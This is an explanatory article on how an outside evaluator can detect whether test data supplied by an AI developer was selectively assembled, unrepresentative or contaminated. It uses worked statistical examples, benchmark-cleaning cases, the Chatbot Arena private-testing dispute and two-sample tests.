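# Checking that test data supplied by an AI developer has not been chosen to flatter its model

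## When the party being tested supplies the test

The result of an AI evaluation is usually a score on a set of test cases, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the rate at which it approves loans for one group compared with another. Often the cases come from the company that built the system. That company may hold the only suitable data, and it may have legal or commercial reasons to release only part of it. It also wants a good result. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Audit Cards* that companies under evaluation, in AI as in other industries, have strong incentives to game the audit. An outsider can run a number of checks on data the company supplies, and which ones are possible depends on what else the outsider has.

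A bank might use a model to decide 20,000 loan applications, then give an outside auditor 2,000 of those decisions as evidence that the model treats men and women alike. The auditor computes the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. Equal rates give 1, and rules often set a minimum of 0.8. The 2,000 decisions cover 1,000 men, of whom 600 got a loan, and 1,000 women, of whom 540 did. The ratio is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90, so the model appears to pass.

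For those 2,000 decisions it is one. Arithmetic alone shows almost nothing about the other 18,000. If the full file holds 10,000 men and 10,000 women, its ratio could lie anywhere from about 0.06 (if the bank refused every remaining woman and approved every remaining man) to 1. But if the bank drew the 2,000 at random, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the ratio for the whole file lies between about 0.84 and 0.97. The records are identical in both cases, so the narrower range depends on the premise that the bank picked them at random.

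The auditor ultimately needs to know how the model will judge new applicants, who are not in the file. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) advises auditors to begin by defining the population on which the model will act, such as the loan applicants in a lender's area. If the sample comes from a different population, the auditor should state the conclusions for that population instead. To apply results from the file to new applicants, the auditor must therefore also assume that they resemble past ones. If the auditor used the 2,000 records to test how well the model predicts default, the result would also depend on the model not having already learned how those loans ended.

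The developer is the party that supplies the data and whose model is being assessed (here, the bank). The evaluator is the outside party that must judge the model from that data. An item is one test case, with its input and its correct answer or label. The supplied set is the items the developer hands over (the bank's 2,000 decisions), and the source pool is all the items the developer could have drawn from (the 20,000 decisions). The target population is the cases the evaluator wants to learn about, usually those the system will handle in use (the bank's future applicants).

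### Selected, unrepresentative, contaminated

Each of the auditor's premises can fail on its own. Selective assembly means choosing items, or whole test sets, because of how the model scores on them. A set is unrepresentative when it differs from the target population in a way that affects the score, whatever the reason. Contamination means that the model has obtained information about the test's answers other than by using the ability under test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. These faults often occur together, and selective assembly will usually make a set unrepresentative, but a check for one fault will miss another that occurs without it.

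Suppose the bank draws its 2,000 decisions by lottery from a file that ends in 2023, and that in 2024 it began lending to self-employed people, whose incomes the model handles badly. An evaluator who compares the supplied set with the source pool will find no fault, because the draw was fair. The score is still wrong for today's applicants, and a larger sample would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which the US regulator of drugs and medical devices wrote for makers of medical tests, warns that adding subjects to a study does nothing to reduce bias, and that leaving out the difficult cases makes a device look better than it is. Careful test makers also leave cases out for good reasons. OpenAI's reviewers filtered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real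 open-source projects, so that each task was clear enough to grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers that filtering necessary but says it left "a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding", in which people describe their problems clearly.

Suppose instead that the bank draws the 2,000 test loans at random from a fully current file, but the model's training data includes all of them, with their outcomes. The test set matches the target population in every column, so comparing its loans with others would not reveal the overlap with the training data. The same test could still give a valid score for a rival's model that had never been trained on those loans.

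The most awkward case is removing faulty test items. Suppose a developer's model gets 70 of 100 items right. An engineer checks the 30 failures, deletes ten that have a wrong answer key, and reports 70 out of 90, or 78%. Every deletion was correct, but nobody checked the 70 passes, some of which may be wrong answers that matched a wrong key. In medical testing this practice is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA gives an example. A laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect older one on 220 patients, and the two agree on 211 (95.9%). It then applies a definitive test to only the nine disagreements and corrects the record wherever the older test was wrong. Agreement rises to 219 (99.5%). Rechecking only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it, so even a coin flip in place of the definitive test would have raised the figure. Both tests were also wrong on seven of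 the patients on whom they agreed, and the laboratory never rechecked them.

AI developers often have good reason to remove test items, because faulty ones are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated auditor over 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged serious faults in 25.7% of them. Human reviewers checked a sample of those findings and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. Removing flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%, so even legitimate cleaning can change results considerably. The choice of which tasks to check for faults also matters. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified, it examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them faulty. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer usable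 and stopped reporting scores on it. A developer who instead deleted the faulty tasks and published the new score would have committed selective assembly, whatever their intent, because the model's score would have guided the choice of tasks.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. It did not use any model's results to choose them, but the set would be slightly unrepresentative if tasks that are hard to run also tend to be hard to solve.

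### Who sees the whole file

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement with three parties. The developer, called the auditee, holds the model and the full dataset but discloses only a subset of the data. The evaluator computes the required fairness measure using only that subset. A supervisory authority, such as the French banking supervisor or a court-appointed expert, has access to the full dataset. The experiments draw samples of 10%, the bank's proportion, and 20% from each of seven files, six of which hold 20,000 people each.

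The authority's access matters because the evaluator holds only the supplied set and has nothing to compare it with. The 2,000 records alone cannot show that the women's approval rate in them is too high. The authority can compute the ratio on all 20,000 decisions, which establishes how the model treated the people in the file. It can also compare the 2,000 with the 20,000, which gives evidence about whether the bank tried to mislead the evaluator. Lafargue and colleagues keep these questions apart because the developer in their setup is liable both for an unfair model and for a subset from which nobody could have judged the model properly. The comparison requires the full file and is still fallible, since some deliberately chosen samples passed every test in their experiments.

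Even full access to the source pool has limits. If the pool is out of date, or if the model trained on it, the supplied set will match the pool perfectly and the score will still be misleading. The authority also has to trust that the file it receives is the complete pool.

### What the evaluator holds

Writers on AI auditing usually classify access by how much of the model an outsider can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where they can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers set in training. Grey-box access lies in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes in this category access to the probabilities that a language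 model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, known as token probabilities. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's internal results.

This last category is important for supplied test data because an evaluator who has all the weights of the bank's model still cannot see which 18,000 decisions the bank withheld. Casper and colleagues therefore list evaluations of data as possible only with outside-the-box access, not with white-box access alone.

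The table below lists resources an evaluator may have and the faults each one lets them check for. A reference sample is a set of cases that the evaluator obtained from the target population without the developer choosing them. Fresh items are new test items that follow the same specification as the supplied set and that the model cannot have seen.

| The evaluator holds | Selective assembly | Unrepresentativeness | Contamination |
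|---|---|---|---|
| The supplied set alone | Only through traces in the records, such as gaps in their numbering | Only against published statistics about the target population | Only by asking whether the items were public before training |
| A reference sample | A mismatch may show, but not its cause | Yes | No, unless the evaluator can also query the model |
| The source pool | Yes | Only as far as the pool matches the target population | No |
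| Query access to the model | Yes, with the source pool: the evaluator can score the items left out | Yes, with a reference sample: the evaluator can score the model on it | In part, from scores on fresh items or from the model reciting test text |
| Token probabilities | No | No | In part, from signs that the test text is unusually familiar to the model |
| Training data | No | No | Yes, for copies of items that the evaluator can recognise |

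Evaluators can check more when they have several kinds of access or data than when they have only one. An evaluator who can query the model and has a large, correctly labelled reference sample hardly needs the supplied set, because they can measure the model's performance directly on the reference sample. Few evaluators have both. Outsiders often have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a developer's own staff may see the whole training pipeline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that, in January 2026, outside access to training data and internal results at the leading companies was highly limited, and that third-party access in general was still at the developer's discretion. Readers of an evaluation often cannot tell what access the evaluator had. Of the 20 reports on advanced AI systems that Staufer and colleagues scored, 13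 gave no information on access and none gave a full account.

### Reading a statistical check

Most of the checks produce a probability, and a few terms recur. In a simplified version of the bank example, the supplied set contains only 20 women. Half of all the women in the full file got a loan, but 15 of these 20 did.

The null hypothesis is the assumption the evaluator is testing, here that the bank drew its sample at random. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions hold. If each of the 20 women in the sample had an even chance of having been approved, the probability of 15 or more approvals would be about 0.02, or about one in 50 random samples.

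*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of these quantities, several of which bear directly on supplied data. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the bank drew the sample honestly. It also does not identify which assumption failed. A clerk may have exported only active accounts, which would remove the refusals without anyone having looked at the ratio. A large p-value does not show that the null hypothesis is true, because the data may fit many other hypotheses just as well, and somebody may even have selected the result because its p-value was large. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence if the developer could run the evaluator's test before handing over the data.

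An evaluator who decides in advance to raise an alarm at 15 or more approvals fixes the false positive rate, the share of honest samples that set off the alarm. Here it is about 2%, so about 21 of every 1,000 honest banks would set it off. Power is the share of faulty samples that the test catches, and it depends on how large the fault is. If the bank's selection method gave each woman in the sample a 70% chance of having been approved instead of 50%, the alarm would sound only 42% of the time, so the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that the bank was honest. With 200 women and an alarm at 115 approvals, the false positive rate stays at about 2% and power rises above 99.9%. In very large samples, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Among 100,000 women, an approval rate of 50.5% gives a p-value below 0.001, though half a percentage point would hardly change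 anyone's view of the bank.

Some detectors give each item a score instead of a yes or no, such as how familiar a text seems to be to a model. The usual summary of such a detector is its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Say that three texts from the training data score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two texts from elsewhere score 0.5 and 0.2. The training text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a training text and an outside text, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The evaluator still has to choose a cut-off before accusing anyone. A cut-off of 0.55 catches two of the three training texts with no false alarms, but a cut-off low enough to catch the third would also flag one of the outside texts.

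## How much choosing the items can change a score

Suppose a model answers 600 of the 1,000 items in a source pool correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. A developer who may choose any 500 of those items to supply can produce any score from 20% to 100%, in steps of 0.2 percentage points. Supplying only items the model answered correctly gives 100%, while supplying all 400 it got wrong and 100 it got right gives 20%.

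A perfect score would look suspicious, but the developer can get a smaller improvement by deleting only some of the failures. Dropping 143 of the 400 failures raises the score from 60% to 70% (600 out of 857), and the evaluator still receives 86% of the pool. Raising the score to 80% takes 250 deletions.

### The best of several random sets

A developer can also raise the score without picking individual items. Suppose they draw 20 random sets of 200 items from a very large pool on which the model's accuracy is 60%, score the model on each set, and hand over the one with the highest score. This is selective assembly, even though each set was drawn at random.

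The score on one random set varies around 60% with a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.46 percentage points. Scores on sets of this size closely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.87 by 3.46 gives a gain of 6.5 points, so the developer would on average report 66.5%.

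| Random sets scored | Average position of the best, in standard errors | Gain with 200 items per set | Gain with 2,000 items per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.7 | 2.7 |

When a developer scores several random sets and reports the best, most of the gain comes from the first few sets, and the gain is smaller when each set has more items. With 200 items per set, a single random set scores 65% or more about one time in twelve, while the best of 20 does so more than four times in five. The winning set usually looks like an ordinary random sample, so a statistical test will often miss the selection. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many sets the developer scored.

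### A slight preference for correct answers

Selection can also be much weaker than this and quite unintended. An engineer might discard items with messy logs, for instance, and failures may leave messier logs than successes. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much such a tendency matters. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity for the gap between a sample's average and the average of the population it came from. For test items it reads:

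score on the supplied set − accuracy on the pool = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the pool that the developer supplies, and σ is the standard deviation of correctness across the pool, which equals √(p(1 − p)) when the model's accuracy on the pool is p. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole pool, between whether the developer supplies an item (1 or 0) and whether the model answers it correctly (1 or 0).

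To derive the formula, let R be the first of those variables and G the second. The score on the supplied set is the pool average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the pool average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. Since this is only algebra, the formula holds however the developer chose the items.

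If a developer supplies 1,000 items from a pool of 10,000, and its model answered 6,000 of the 10,000 correctly, then f is 0.1, the middle term is 3, and σ is 0.49. With a correlation of 0.05, the bias is 0.05 × 3 × 0.49 = 0.073, so the model scores about 67% on the supplied set instead of 60%. Each item it answered correctly had an 11.2% chance of being supplied, and each item it failed had an 8.2% chance. A correlation of 0.05 is larger than it sounds, because even a set made up entirely of correct answers would have a correlation of just 0.27 in this example.

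Meng also converts the bias into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn items that would give the same typical error. That number is at most f / (1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation, here 400 / 9, or about 44. The 1,000 supplied items therefore estimate the pool's accuracy no better than about 44 random ones would. An evaluator who treated them as random would report 67% ± about 3 points and wrongly rule out the true accuracy of 60%.

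If a developer supplied 100,000 items from a pool of a million, with the same correlation, the bias would still be 7 points and the set would still be only as informative as about 44 random items, but the stated margin would shrink to 0.3 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Random sampling avoids the paradox because the correlation it produces shrinks as the pool grows, from around 0.01 in a pool of 10,000 to around 0.001 in a pool of a million.

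Even when nobody is choosing the results, a very small correlation between people's answers and whether they report them can make a survey much less accurate. From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users that drew about 250,000 responses a week. Harvard (2021) reported that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10.

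The survey's designers disputed what that number meant. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but pointed out that Meng's identity applies only to estimating a population average and assumes that people answer accurately. They found that on 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date, it ranked the states by vaccination rate as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have.

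The identity does not account for measurement errors, such as errors in the answer key. A biased set may still rank two models correctly if the selection affected both alike. That condition fails if the developer chose items by looking at one model's answers.

The evaluator cannot calculate the correlation from the supplied set, because every item in it has R = 1, but they can calculate how large a correlation would overturn their conclusion. Suppose the model scores 67% on the 1,000 items and the required accuracy is 65%. If its true accuracy on the pool were exactly 65%, a correlation of 0.014 would be enough to produce the 67% score. At that correlation, items the model gets right have a 10.3% chance of inclusion and items it gets wrong have a 9.4% chance. A pass that such a small difference could explain is weak evidence unless the evaluator knows how the developer drew the items.

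### Bounds on what the missing items could show

An evaluator who knows the size of the full pool can set limits on the model's accuracy without seeing the missing items. Suppose the developer supplies 800 of 1,000 items and the model gets 760 of them right, or 95%. Its accuracy on the full pool must be between 76%, if it failed all 200 missing items, and 96%, if it answered them all correctly. These limits hold whatever the developer's reasons for leaving items out.

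The gap between the limits always equals the share of items withheld, here 20 points. The method is therefore useful when few items are missing and almost useless otherwise. For the 1,000 items from a pool of 10,000, the limits are about 7% and 97%. The method also depends on an honest count of the pool.

The evaluator can use the same arithmetic to find the score the model would need on the withheld items. If the requirement were 90% on the whole pool, the model would need 900 correct answers, including at least 140 on the 200 withheld items. The evaluator can then ask whether that 70% is plausible, given why the developer withheld them. If the reason was privacy law, the developer could report the model's score on those items without releasing them, though the evaluator would have to trust that number.

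### Choosing whole datasets

Developers often report results on several datasets, and they can also choose which datasets to include. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this choice could change a ranking. The researchers ran 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical formulas to neural networks, on 13 benchmark datasets and ranked the methods by forecasting error. For each method, they looked for the combination of datasets on which it ranked highest.

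With four datasets, reportedly the number most studies use, six of the 13 methods could rank first if the datasets were chosen to favor them, and ten could rank in the top three. With three datasets, seven could rank first and twelve in the top three. With six datasets, ten could still rank in the top three. Informer, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, could be made to look like the best method using as many as five datasets.

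An author who selects four of the thirteen datasets has 715 possible groups to choose from. Unlike the gains from the lucky random sets, these gains come from real differences between datasets, so putting more data in each dataset would not remove them. The experiment measures what researchers could report by selecting datasets this way, not how often they do so.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) also shows how choosing datasets can make a poor method look good. Its authors took a standard way of comparing two series of measurements and deliberately made it worse by discarding the first quarter of each series. Tests on the archive's full collection confirmed that the altered method was poor, yet it beat the standard one on all 20 datasets they chose to report. They also mention a published paper that used 48 of the 85 datasets then in the archive. They note that an outsider has essentially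 no way to know whether authors chose such a subset before computing any results.

Besides choosing the items, a developer who has seen scores can try several prompts, change the software that grades the answers, or compare their model with a poorly tuned rival. If they publish only the best combination, the best-of-several arithmetic also applies, even if the test items never changed. An evaluator should therefore ask how many prompts and settings the developer tried, as well as how many sets of items.

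### Choosing the model instead of the items

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors write the prompts, so there is no fixed list of items to choose from. Two anonymous models answer each prompt, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, excluding ties. Developers could still be selective, because the operator let them test several unreleased versions of a model privately and published a score only for a version they released.

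In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. In contests they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They could not see how those versions scored, so they ran simulations and entered models of their own to find out what a developer could gain. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

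They submitted two identical copies of one small model, which scored 1069 and 1052 points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The simulations suggested larger gains, but the paper reports their size inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text.

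LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test several versions, that the simulated gains resulted from a spread of scores the researchers chose, and that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise. The arithmetic supports the last point. Each rating had a margin of about 22 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who publishes only the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimated that benefit at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

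*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator, identifies the main disagreement by arguing that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find the best version of a model, since some versions really are better than others. Only the part of the winning score that comes from luck is an error, and new votes remove it. This is a good answer if the developer releases the winning version and if doing well on the leaderboard means being better in general.

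Llama 4 failed the first of those conditions. Meta's entry, labelled "experimental", reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed it was the publicly released model, but that model behaved differently. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised for human preference. Yann LeCun, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

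The leaderboard has since changed its rules. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that gives the public early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. The programmer Simon Willison made a related objection to LMArena's first reply, arguing that the unpublished scores would have helped the public judge how well companies build models.

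A developer can also choose among models that have nearly the same overall accuracy but often disagree about individual people. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on each of four public datasets about credit, income and rearrest. They varied ordinary choices such as the type of model and the random starting point, and kept the models whose prediction error was no more than 1% worse than that of a model chosen in good faith. They then counted the people in the test data for whom at least one of these models reversed the good-faith model's decision.

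The share was 4.6% in the census income data, 12.8% for home-equity credit, 38.4% for rearrest and 48.5% for German bank loans, where the test data covered only 200 people. Each person was counted separately, and no single model reversed all of those decisions. When Chou and colleagues also required the models to match on other measures of performance and fairness, the shares fell to between 3.4% and 35.0%.

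Figures for a whole dataset also changed. In a study of Californian wildfires, the good-faith model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change. Other models within the same 1% tolerance gave values from −11% to 48%. The extra performance checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%.

Checks on the supplied set cannot detect this kind of choice, because the items may be a fair sample. Access to the training code and data does not reveal it either, since the chosen model did come from them. Chou and colleagues conclude that an auditor would also need a plan for the model search, registered before the search began.

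Searching among models can have a good purpose. A bank might compare 20 equally accurate lending models and adopt the one that treats men and women most alike. Its customers would benefit, although the chosen model's ratio on the test loans would probably be a little flattering. The evaluator should check that the bank is using that model, and measure the ratio again on loans that were not used to choose it.

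### When leaving items out is legitimate

Because faulty test items are common, banning all exclusions would make results less accurate. An exclusion rule is easiest to defend when it doesn't depend on whether the model answered correctly, and when the developer wrote it before seeing any scores and applied it to every item in the pool. A developer may also leave out a whole category of cases, such as a bank's business loans, and narrow the claim to match.

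Even a legitimate exclusion can leave the test set unrepresentative. For example, if a hospital has to withhold the records of patients who refused consent, the evaluator still has to allow for the missing cases, perhaps by using the bounds above.

A log of exclusions would let the evaluator see how much each rule changed the result. The log below is an invented example for the pool of 1,000 items with 600 correct answers.

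| Reason for removal | Items removed | Correct among those removed | Accuracy on the items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | – | 60.0% |
| Duplicate of another item | 50 | 31 (62%) | 59.9% |
| Wrong answer key | 60 | 22 (37%) | 61.5% |
| Ambiguous wording | 90 | 9 (10%) | 67.3% |

Removing duplicates made almost no difference. The model scored low on the items with wrong keys, but this is expected, because a good answer will usually fail to match a wrong key. To rule out discrepant resolution, the evaluator should ask whether the developer checked the keys of all 1,000 items or only those the model failed. Correcting a key and rescoring the item is usually better than deleting the item.

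The 90 items removed as ambiguous account for most of the rise, and the model failed 81 of them. They may be items nobody could answer, or someone may have searched the model's failures for faults. To find out, the evaluator could mix these items with a random selection of those left in, hide the model's answers, and ask reviewers to apply the wording rule to all of them. If the reviewers find many of the retained items just as ambiguous, the developer did not apply the rule evenly. Another model's scores with and without the removed items are weaker evidence. Removing bad questions should raise most models' scores, while removing one model's failures will usually raise that model's score most. But many models fail hard questions, so some improvement in another model's score does not show that the developer removed items fairly.

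The log should list every item in the original pool, including those removed, and give the rule behind each decision, its date and who made it. It should also record whether that person could see the model's scores, and how many item sets, models and settings the developer tried before choosing what to report. Readers can judge the exclusions if they have the results for both the full and the reduced sets.

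But the developer writes this log and could do so after the fact. The dates are good evidence only if someone else can confirm them, for example because the developer gave the rules to an outsider before running the model.

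## Testing whether a supplied sample is representative

An evaluator who has reference data to compare with the supplied set can run a two-sample test. The test measures how much the two sets differ, then calculates how often two random samples from the same population would differ by at least that much. Passing the test supports the conclusion that the supplied set is representative only if the reference data describe the right population, the test covers the features that affect the score, and it has enough power to detect a difference that matters.

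To check whether the bank picked its 2,000 loans fairly from its file, the evaluator or a supervisory authority compares them with the 18,000 it left out. The evaluator needs a reference sample from outside the file to check whether the loans resemble future applicants, but the same tests work for both comparisons.

### One column at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single numerical column, such as income. For every income level x, the evaluator computes F(x), the share of supplied applicants who earn x or less, and G(x), the same share in the reference sample. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares at any income:

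D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

If 38% of the supplied applicants earn £30,000 or less, against 50% of the reference sample, and the gap is no wider at any other income, then D is 0.12.

Whether 0.12 is a lot depends on the sample sizes, n and m. The usual rule for large samples, which *A connective differentiation of textual production in interaction networks* (2014) sets out in an appendix, is to raise an alarm when

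D > c × √((n + m) / (n × m))

with c = 1.36 for a false positive rate of 5%. With 200 records in each sample the square root is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.136 and a gap of 0.12 passes. With 2,000 in each, the threshold drops to 0.043, and the same gap is nearly three times too large.

The smaller of the two samples largely determines the threshold. If the bank supplies 2,000 loans but the evaluator has only 200 reference loans, the threshold is 0.101, and more supplied data could not bring it below 0.096. Collecting more reference cases would help more.

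Most files have many columns, and testing each one at the 5% level produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated columns, an honest sample would fail at least one test 64% of the time. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of how to detect changes in the data that reach a model, uses the Bonferroni correction, which raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of columns. For 20 columns, this raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov thresholds to about 0.183 for samples of 200 and 0.058 for samples of 2,000, which makes real differences somewhat harder to detect.

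Column-by-column tests also miss changes that affect only the correlations between columns, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out. Suppose half the applicants in the bank's file are women, and the bank approved 64% of the men and 50% of the women, or 57% overall. A supplied set that is half women, with 57% of each sex approved, would match the file exactly on sex and on decisions. Its disparate impact ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher, would be 1, while the file's is 0.78. The evaluator can catch this by testing men's and women's approvals separately. But 20 columns form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so checking every combination this way is impractical.

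### Comparing whole records

Several tests compare all the columns at once. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the records of one sample to turn it into the other. For one column and two samples of equal size, the evaluator sorts both and averages the differences. Incomes of 20, 30 and 40 thousand pounds, compared with 25, 30 and 50 thousand, give (5 + 0 + 10) / 3, or 5 thousand pounds. For whole records the definition is

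W = min over all pairings of (1/n) × Σ distance(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the reference record paired with supplied record xᵢ. The evaluator has to put the columns on comparable scales first, since otherwise incomes in pounds would swamp ages in years.

Adding columns makes the Wasserstein distance hard to estimate. With k columns, where k is three or more, the error shrinks only in proportion to n to the power −1/k, where n is the number of records (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015, *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*). Halving the error over ten columns therefore takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many records, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

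Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a similarity score for each pair of records, which statisticians call a kernel. A common choice is exp(−distance² / γ²), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls, and a common rule of thumb makes it the median distance between records. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the supplied set) + (average similarity within the reference sample) − 2 × (average similarity across the two)

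If those averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.08. When both samples come from the same population, MMD² is close to zero because records are about as similar across the samples as within them.

The evaluator needs a threshold to interpret the 0.08 and the 5 thousand pounds, and can find one by shuffling. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) lays out the steps. The evaluator pools the two samples, shuffles the records, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. Shuffling removes any real difference between the samples, so a thousand repetitions show how large the statistic gets by chance. If fewer than 50 of the thousand results reach the value for the original samples, the p-value is below about 0.05.

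The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares of records that fall into each category:

KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is category i's share of the supplied set and qᵢ its share of the full file. The bank's 2,000 loans contained 540 approved women, 460 refused women, 600 approved men and 400 refused men. Suppose the authority opens the file and finds 10,000 women and 10,000 men, with 45% of the women and 60% of the men approved. The true ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.75, compared with 0.90 in the supplied set. The four shares are 0.27, 0.23, 0.30 and 0.20 in the supplied set and 0.225, 0.275, 0.30 and 0.20 in the file, which gives a divergence of 0.0081.

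To set the threshold, Lafargue and colleagues have the authority draw many random samples of the same size as the supplied set from the full file, compute the divergence of each, and take the value that 95% of them stay below. For 2,000 loans from this file, the threshold is about 0.0018, so the supplied set, with a divergence of 0.0081, fails clearly. If the bank had supplied only 200 loans in the same proportions, the divergence would be the same, but the threshold would be about 0.019 and the set would pass.

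If the supplied set contains a kind of record that the file lacks, the divergence is infinite, which helps to expose invented or altered records. But the divergence is useless when there are too many categories. If every record in the file is unique, each supplied loan makes up 1/2,000 of the set and 1/20,000 of the file, so the divergence is ln(10), or 2.30, whichever loans the bank picked. Twenty yes-or-no columns are enough to make more than a million categories, so the evaluator has to group records before using this test.

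Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure for two samples of equal size. The evaluator labels each supplied record 0 and each reference record 1, shuffles them together, and sets some aside. They train a classifier on the rest to predict the label, then measure its accuracy on the records set aside. If both samples come from one population, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard error of 1 / (2√t), where t is the number of records set aside.

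The table shows how large a difference must be for each test to flag it at the 5% level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and classifier rows are for a reference sample as large as the supplied set, and the classifier row also assumes the evaluator sets aside half of all the records. The Kullback–Leibler row is for the bank's file of 20,000 loans.

| Test | Measure | Supplied set of 200 | Supplied set of 2,000 |
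|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, one column | Largest gap | 0.136 | 0.043 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 20 columns with Bonferroni | Largest gap | 0.183 | 0.058 |
| Kullback–Leibler, sex and decision | Divergence | 0.019 | 0.0018 |
| Classifier | Accuracy | 55.8% | 51.8% |

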